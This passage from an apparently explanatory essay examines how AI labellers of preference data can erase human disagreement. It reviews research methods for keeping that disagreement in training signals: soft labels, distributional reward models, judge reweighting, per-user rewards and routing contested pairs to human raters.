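| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Opinion is split, and the label should be 0.6 | Only if it can predict the split |
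| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | The result depends on a fair voting rule | Not by itself |

Under the authority model in the last row, a label that omits the 40% isn't necessarily bad, as long as the public had a say in choosing it. Majority rule is a common way to settle a vote fairly, so a representative panel could legitimately pick a single winner on the music question.

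AI labellers are well suited to extension. Designers can write down what they want, compare the labels with their own judgments and relabel the data if the two differ. Coyne considers this role appropriate for questions of style, because developers have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds and the public has no comparable claim. Much of the disagreement about ordinary pairs is about style, so it may often be acceptable for an AI labeller to apply the developer's house style, even though some users would prefer another. Extension also keeps the developer clearly responsible for the result.

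Whether AI labels can serve as evidence depends on their accuracy. A developer can check a label about a medicine against a reference work. AI labels have a much worse record on matters of opinion, where neither direct forecasts nor panels of different models have matched well how human raters divide.

Authority is the hardest role for an AI labeller to fill. On Coyne's account, it requires a random or representative selection of raters from the public and a developer who agrees to be bound by the result. A language model isn't a member of the public, so even one that predicted every vote perfectly would only show what people would have decided, and its labels wouldn't have the authority of an actual vote.

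The human raters that AI replaces seldom had democratic authority either, so it would be unfair to criticize only AI for lacking it. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none, and notes that representative pools are rare because they are so expensive. Replacing a few hundred crowd workers with a language model therefore usually gives up little democratic legitimacy.

Coyne also argues that the evidence model doesn't apply when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the matter. The choice is then between extension and authority, and Coyne recommends authority for political controversies. One example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the public should decide whether the model refuses. The risk is that a representative panel might vote for silence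 about an established fact. Anyone who thinks models should always state such facts will want to limit what the panel can decide.

Developers may also claim that labels play one role while using them in another. Coyne warns that a company can present its labels as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control itself, which makes others seem responsible. AI labels could obscure responsibility in the same way if a developer calls them neutral when its own staff wrote the principles behind them.

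### What a written constitution changes

The best reply to these worries is that a constitution at least makes some of the values explicit, whereas nobody writes down the tastes of a pool of human raters. Anyone can read a published constitution, criticise it and ask for changes.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the most prominent current example. Anthropic published it for anyone to reuse and, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic describes it as an account of its own intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and names the employees who wrote most of it, so it is openly an example of what Coyne calls the extension model.

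Anthropic also has specific rules for contested topics. On a page about political even-handedness, Anthropic lists these aims among others:

- Claude should avoid offering political opinions that nobody asked for.
- It should give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that their supporters would recognise.
- It should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

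Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) likewise promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers to political questions. The rule about giving several perspectives is a form of Overton pluralism, and the rule about making the best case on request is a form of steerable pluralism. None of these rules requires Claude to express views in proportion to how many people hold them, so a label of 0.6 for concerts would not be the natural target.

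There is some evidence that models can answer political questions even-handedly. Fortune (2025) reported that in Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have since released newer models. More importantly, the test measured how models answer users, not how they judge responses, so a high score is little evidence that the same model would label contested pairs evenly.

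Reading a constitution also isn't enough to predict the labels. Young points out that no theory yet explains which direction a given text will select. Well-meant phrases such as "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might favour harmful answers without anyone noticing, so Young recommends testing a constitution by its effects. Anthropic's approach makes prediction harder still, because the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, which it acknowledges comes at some expense of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It is harder for a developer to check whether a labeller showed wisdom than whether it followed the rule "prefer the answer that covers both sides".

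Coyne identifies a related problem in Constitutional AI. The designers choose the principles, but how a word like "harmful" applies to a particular case depends on the labelling model, which learned the word from its training text. The labels reflect both the designers' preferences and how the many writers of that text used such words, and the designers directly control only the first.

In one variation, Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles and an AI labeller applies them. Coyne argues that the labels then extend that group's judgment rather than the company's. This answers much of the objection about authority, because people have made the decision and the model only carries it out.

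It works less well for particular disputes. People who disagree about concerts may all endorse the principle "respect different tastes", which gives a labeller no reason to prefer either side. If the public is divided over a principle, someone still has to choose a voting rule, and a simple majority could exclude the minority's principle.

### When both answers take a side

Rules about balance are most useful when the labeller has a balanced answer to choose. Suppose one answer to the music question describes the appeal of both concerts and recordings, and the other argues only for concerts. A labeller that follows Anthropic's rules should prefer the first. LLM judges seem to favour balance in some settings. When GPT-4o scored the two texts about vegetarianism separately, it criticised the text for neglecting the other side in five of its six comments.

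The same rule doesn't help if one answer argues only for concerts and the other only for recordings. The natural label is a tie, but a prompt like Lee and colleagues' doesn't offer one. The labeller must then choose on other grounds, such as which text cites more sources. The objection to AI labels is strongest in these cases.

Young's formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the first number in each direction measures how far an answer favours concerts over recordings, and the second measures how fairly it treats both. Concert lovers' values might point along (0.87, 0.5) and recording lovers' along (−0.87, 0.5), so the groups want opposite verdicts but both value fairness. If the model's answers vary equally in both respects, a constitution that selects fairness, (0, 1), gives each group a gain of 0.5. If the answers are all equally one-sided and differ only in which side they favour,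 selecting fairness changes nothing, and any constitution that favours concerts helps concert lovers exactly as much as it hurts recording lovers.

How often this happens depends on the subject. When Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions without inviting a neutral verdict, it took a side on 22% of the political controversies from ProCon and 79% of the moral conflicts from Reddit. Two answers to the same question would both take a side about 5% of the time on ProCon and 62% on Reddit if it took sides at random, or 22% and 79% if it always took sides on the same questions.

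These are rough estimates for one old model that classified its own answers, and a policy in the middle of training may be less balanced. Many of the pairs would also contain two answers on the same side, so the labeller would not have to choose between sides. But the gap between the two subjects is large. A labeller probably has to pick a side less often on immigration, where developers have worked hard on balance, than on a Reddit question such as whether someone was wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift.

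## Methods that keep disagreement in the training signal

When both answers take a side and the labeller must choose one, better instructions can't keep the side that wasn't chosen in the data. Developers have to change something else, and researchers have tried changing the answers that raters compare, the form of the label, the reward model, the judge and the policy. Every method still needs some human judgments, though the number varies a lot.

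### Answers that differ enough to divide people

A label can record a disagreement only if the two answers differ in a way that people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, nobody can express a preference for the religious one, however many raters the developer hires.

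The researchers prepared answers to 60 everyday prompts and chose most of the answers to span two differences in values known from international surveys. One runs from religion and tradition to secular reasoning, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. About 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked their favourite answers. Their preferences centred on the balanced answers and spread in every direction. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

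The spread among individuals is partly noise. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, so a score on one dimension is based on about seven choices, and even people choosing at random would get noticeably different scores. Noise doesn't explain why the models' scores all fall in one corner while people's scores are centred on the middle.

Developers usually get candidate answers by running the same prompt several times with some randomness. In sets of four answers produced this way, the average model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably help, since it can change the words of an answer without changing its values. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt didn't name either value.

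They then tried to steer models towards each set of values with prompting, imitation, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. All four methods worked much better with the varied answers from one model than with ordinary answers from 21 models. This test shows that a model can learn each preference separately, which suits steerable pluralism, but not that a single model would reproduce a split in people's preferences.

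The researchers used the same technique to collect 233,319 human comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. Ten labels give a rough estimate of how opinion divides. If people split 60/40, the split in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

More varied answers could even make matters worse if the labels still come from a one-sided AI labeller. For example, if the candidates include both secular and religious answers, a labeller that reliably prefers the secular ones will train the policy away from the religious ones, whereas it has no religious answers to reject when every candidate is secular.

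### Labels that record more than a winner

One way to soften a single human label is to estimate how many other people would agree with it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness to imitate a group of raters. If *k* of the *n* judgments favour the first answer, the pair gets a margin of

*m* = |*k* − *n*/2| / (*n*/2).

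The margin *m* is 1 when the synthetic raters' judgments split ten to none, 0.2 when they split six to four, and 0 when they split five to five. The researchers subtracted *m* from the gap between the two answers' scores in the usual reward-model formula. The more the raters agreed, the further apart the reward model has to score the answers to fit the label.

This gives clear pairs more weight, but it doesn't produce the right score gap on contested ones. At the start of training, when the scores are equal, a pair with a margin of 0.2 still pushes them apart about three-quarters as hard as a pair with a margin of 1. If the pair has only one human label, training also keeps pushing the scores apart however wide the gap becomes, whereas the right gap for a 60/40 split is 0.405.

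To test the method, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three people to guess how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these guesses stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers. The biggest improvement in the second group, from 0.25 to 0.38, was on datasets the model hadn't trained on, but that result comes from only 34 pairs. The test also relied on people's guesses about the split and did not collect real votes.

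The method is cheap because it needs no new human labels for training, but this is also its main weakness. If Llama picks concerts ten times out of ten, the music question gets a margin of 1 and training treats it as unanimous. Repeatedly sampling one model is a poor way to find out how people's preferences split, and Padmakumar and colleagues themselves call the evidence for synthetic raters mixed.

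The alternative is to collect several human ratings and keep them all. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they gave different scores roughly 85% of the time. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity.

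| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the methods also left very different amounts of training data. Keeping everything left 5,475 ratings, while requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 answers. This difference probably explains much of the poor result in the last row.

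Averaging the ratings gives only one label per answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, while the average is 2.3, which the researchers rounded to 2, so the average still reflects some of the disagreement. The strong result for averaging is encouraging for soft labels, which are also averages, and suggests that a developer may not need to train on every rating separately.

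But lowering toxicity is a different goal from preserving a range of views. The researchers collected only each model's most likely answer to every prompt, so the experiment can't show how often a model would have expressed another view. The toxicity measure also isn't neutral between raters, since the men in the study rated the same answers as less toxic than the women did.

Training a separate model for each group, such as women or conservatives, would still mean combining ratings from people who disagree. Models trained on women's ratings did produce slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, but agreement within each group was low, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

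### Reward models that predict a spread

To capture the disagreement that a single score hides, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict two numbers for each answer, the average reward and how much it varies between people. They treat the reward as a bell curve. The difference between two answers' rewards is then a bell curve as well, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

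The last term accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, the researchers based ρ on the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

Each label covers a section of the curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The same limits apply to negative differences. The area under each section is the predicted share of raters who will give that label. Training brings these predicted shares as close as possible to the labels people gave.

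Suppose the case for concerts leads the case for recordings by 0.4 on average. The table shows how the predicted labels depend on the standard deviation of this difference.

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts significantly better | 1% | 29% |
| Concerts slightly better | 41% | 19% |
| Tie | 54% | 19% |
| Recordings slightly better | 4% | 16% |
| Recordings significantly better | practically 0% | 17% |

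In the first case, most people find the answers about equal. In the second, those who choose a side split roughly 60/40, and many feel strongly. A standard reward model that learned an average lead of 0.4 in both cases would not distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when it predicts both 1s and 5s. The next table compares these models with a standard one trained on every rater's label. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer a rater preferred. Detection is the AUROC for finding pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite answers, where 0.5 is chance.

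| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Bradley-Terry) | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |

The new models detect contested pairs better than chance and predict preferences about as well as the standard model. The earlier method in the last row learned only which answer won, ignoring ties and the strength of each preference. Its weaker results suggest that developers should record ties and preference strength, although the method also differed from the new models in treating the two answers' rewards as independent.

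Detection at this level is weak. Strongly contested pairs make up about 11% of MultiPref. If the detection scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the most suspicious tenth of the data would find only about 18% of the contested pairs, roughly twice as many as random flagging would, and about four in five flags would be wrong. That might be accurate enough for choosing which pairs to show to more people, but a developer who deleted the flagged pairs would lose many useful ones and keep most of the contested ones.

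These models need several human ratings for each of thousands of training pairs, but can then be applied to new pairs without more ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs or treating them specially during reinforcement learning. They didn't train a policy this way, so their work doesn't show whether its answers would become more varied.

### Changing what a judge gives weight to

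Many disagreements about ordinary answers are about which qualities matter most. When Cao and colleagues asked people about 21 cases that had divided LLM judges, pairs of raters agreed 92.8% of the time on single qualities, such as which answer was more specific, but only 57.6% of the time on which answer was better. The researchers chose two or three qualities for each case, so agreement might be lower on qualities that are harder to see.

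If people see the same qualities and rank them differently, a developer can keep a judge's observations and change how much each one counts. For each judge and dataset, Cao and colleagues fitted a weight for each of the 87 qualities the judge had compared, so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇).

Here each *d* records which answer has more of a quality, *b* is a constant, and σ is the function the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a score gap into a probability. The weights come from the labels the developer wants the judge to match, and the judge doesn't change.

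Across 21 judges, reweighting raised agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs held back for testing. Part of this gain came from a benchmark where obvious style differences made the labels easy to predict. Without that benchmark, the gain was about four points.

Reweighting also needs few labels. In a direct comparison with 256 labels per dataset, reweighting improved all four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points, while the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.9. Fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges when it could use all the training labels. Reweighting takes a lot of computation, because asking about 87 qualities in both answer orders requires 174 model calls per pair. Asking about only the six most important qualities took 12 calls and kept at least 70% of the gain.

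The standards can conflict. In one dataset the preferred answers tended to be the wordier ones, and in another the less wordy ones. If a dataset mixes people who like detail with people who like brevity, and 60% like detail, a single set of weights will tend to favour detail for everyone. A developer could instead fit separate weights to each group, then give each user answers chosen by the matching judge. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, because they fitted weights to whole datasets.

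Reweighting suits disagreements about length and technical depth, but it would help less with the music question. Two people may agree that the argument for concerts is clearer and the argument for recordings is more detailed, yet each may choose the one that favors what they enjoy. No weighting of clarity and detail would capture that preference unless the developer also counted the position a response takes as a quality.

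### Learning a reward for each user

Developers can also leave the disagreement unresolved until they know who the user is. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated driving and robot control. In a simulated kitchen, for instance, one user wants the robot to open the microwave and another wants it to move the kettle. The training data contain both users' comparisons without their names.

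The method turns each recording of the robot's behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, to these differences. Averaging would largely cancel out a preference for concerts and a preference for recorded music, but principal component analysis can find the line that has these preferences at opposite ends. The researchers keep both ends because some users will want one and some the other.

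A new user then answers a few comparisons. The method gives more weight to the directions that fit their choices, sums the weighted directions into a personal reward, and trains a policy on it.

With four possible kitchen tasks, the method trained on anonymous labels correctly predicted 72% of new simulated users' comparisons, against 55% for a single shared reward model. But the resulting robot completed the task its user wanted only 5% of the time. When the training data identified which labels came from the same user, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 78%, but the robot succeeded 66% of the time. On a simpler task of reaching for different targets, the anonymous version produced clearly better behaviour than the shared reward model.

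The kitchen result suggests that predicting preferences may not be enough, yet most work on personal reward models for language models has gone no further. It also points to an easy way for developers to improve their data. They can attach an anonymous code to each rater's labels, which links one person's choices without revealing who they are.

The results of these simulations may not carry over to chatbots, because each simulated user wanted one clearly defined thing, while a real user may want brevity on one question and detail on the next. Training a separate large language model for every user would also be impractical, though a developer could use each user's personal reward to choose among answers from a shared model.

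The method also depends on conflicting labels. If an AI labeller had favoured concerts in every comparison, the data would contain no difference between the two tastes for the method to find. A user who loves recordings could then answer any number of questions about live music, but the model would not have learned the preference those answers express.

### Treating dissent as unreliability

Some researchers instead try to remove disagreement from the signal. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair of answers has a hidden true preference, which can be for either answer or a tie. They estimate this preference and each rater's reliability together. Raters who often match the current estimates are treated as more reliable and count for more in the next round. The process repeats until the estimates settle.

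Huang and colleagues drop the pairs whose estimated true preference is a tie. Their estimates put ties at 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple voting. They give the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree. If all raters are equally reliable, a three-to-two vote gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one, and it still pushes the policy towards the majority's answer.

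This usually, but not always, improved win rates on two benchmarks that use LLM judges to measure general answer quality. For one version of Llama 3 trained with DPO, for example, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. On HelpSteer2, the researchers didn't know who had given each rating, so they treated all first ratings as one person's, all second ratings as another's, and so on. The improvements there are therefore weak evidence that the method identifies reliable people.

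The approach makes sense for careless clicks, and dropping a contested pair is better than training on a false consensus. But it can go badly wrong when the dissenters are consistent. Suppose ten people label many pairs like the music question, and the same six always choose concerts while the other four always choose recordings. If the procedure starts from the majority vote, it will treat the six as always right and the four as always wrong.

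The four then get very low reliability scores, so the six appear to agree almost perfectly and the pair receives nearly full weight. A vote for recordings even counts as evidence for concerts, because the rater who cast it is scored as consistently wrong. Real raters also label many questions on which they agree with everyone else, which would make the effect much milder. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical tool and needn't be the one correct answer, but the calculation for these pairs works as if it were.

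### Sending only some pairs to people

Human labels cost far more than AI labels, so one compromise is to use an LLM judge for clear pairs and people for contested ones. Usually, people are given the pairs about which the judge is least certain. Lail (2026) argues in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that this wastes human effort, because a judge can be uncertain for two reasons. People may really disagree, which more labels won't change, or the judge may be unable to predict how they divide, which more labels can fix.

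To separate the two, Lail asks a judge to predict how a group of people would label an item. A regression on existing human labels then estimates how many labels the prediction is worth. Suppose a 60/40 prediction for the music question is worth five labels, so it counts as three votes for concerts and two for recordings. If ten people then vote six to four for concerts, the total is nine to six.

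The overall uncertainty is the entropy of the estimated split. Part of it is the division that would remain if the true split were known, and the rest comes from not knowing the split. For the music question, Lail's formula gives these values in bits:

| Evidence | Overall uncertainty | Division among people | Not knowing the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's prediction alone | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
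| With ten people's votes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| With 100 people's votes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A developer who ranked questions by overall uncertainty would keep paying people to answer this one even after 100 votes, whereas one who ranked them by the last column would soon move on to other questions.

Lail tested the method with a GPT-5.6 model on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. These aren't preference pairs, but with so many labels, the true split of human opinion on each pair is unusually well known. Each pair started the test with zero to ten human labels. When Lail sent the top-ranked tenth to people, ranking by uncertainty about the split removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by overall uncertainty removed 8.2.

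The much simpler rule of picking the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. In the regression, the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every item, each worth roughly five labels, so only the number of human labels distinguished one item from another. Lail acknowledges this and says that no public dataset yet allows a decisive test. In a separate experiment with simulated dice, whose true odds were known, the method separated the two kinds of uncertainty as intended.

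Lail's argument implies a different division of labour between models and human raters. If an AI labeller could reliably predict a 60/40 split, the developer could use 0.6 as a soft label and reserve human raters for questions whose split is unknown. Models have predicted splits on preference pairs poorly, so for now many contested pairs would still need human raters. Any dispute that the developer wants the public to decide would also need people.

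### When the labeller is sure of one side

Any routing rule that relies on the labeller's own doubts will miss disagreement that the labeller fails to detect. If the labeller gives concerts a probability of 0.95, the music question looks as clear as one about a restaurant bill, and no person sees it. Lail's results suggest this is a realistic worry. On the sentence pairs, the judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, yet its predicted splits typically put about 24 people in 100 under the wrong label. Its confidence gave no useful indication of where the errors were.

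Separating the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't close the gap by itself. The table applies Lail's formula to two judges before anyone has voted, one predicting a 60/40 split and the other 95/5.

| Judge's prediction | Labels the prediction is worth | Overall uncertainty | Not knowing the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 95/5 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 95/5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

If both predictions count as five labels, the accurate prediction would go to people before the one-sided one under either measure. The second measure reverses this order only if the regression has learned to give less weight to the one-sided prediction, as in the last row. The regression can learn this from human labels on similar questions, but not from the judge's confidence on this question.

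In Lail's simulations, overconfidence was hardest to handle when the judge's confidence had no relation to its accuracy. The regression's advantage over ranking by overall uncertainty then fell to under 4 percentage points, though adding a moderately good signal from outside the judge, of how familiar each item was, raised it to about 24. When the judge was most confident where it was least accurate, the regression learned to treat high confidence as a sign of low accuracy and kept an advantage of about 50 points.

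Warning signs could also come from outside the labeller. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can flag a pair even when the AI labeller is certain, though with many false alarms. A panel of other models would help less than its size suggests, because the models' errors are correlated.

The most dependable check is to show people a random sample of pairs, including those on which the labeller is confident. At Lee and colleagues' rough price for human labels, having five people judge 1,000 pairs out of 100,000 would cost about $3,350, a twentieth of the price of a single human label on every pair. If people split 60/40 on a pair, a group of five will include both views about 91% of the time. The developer could then find the kinds of question on which the labeller is confident but people disagree, and send more of those to people. The sample would still miss disagreement on rare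 subjects. If only one pair in 1,000 concerns a particular dispute, the sample will contain about one example, which is too few to reveal a pattern.
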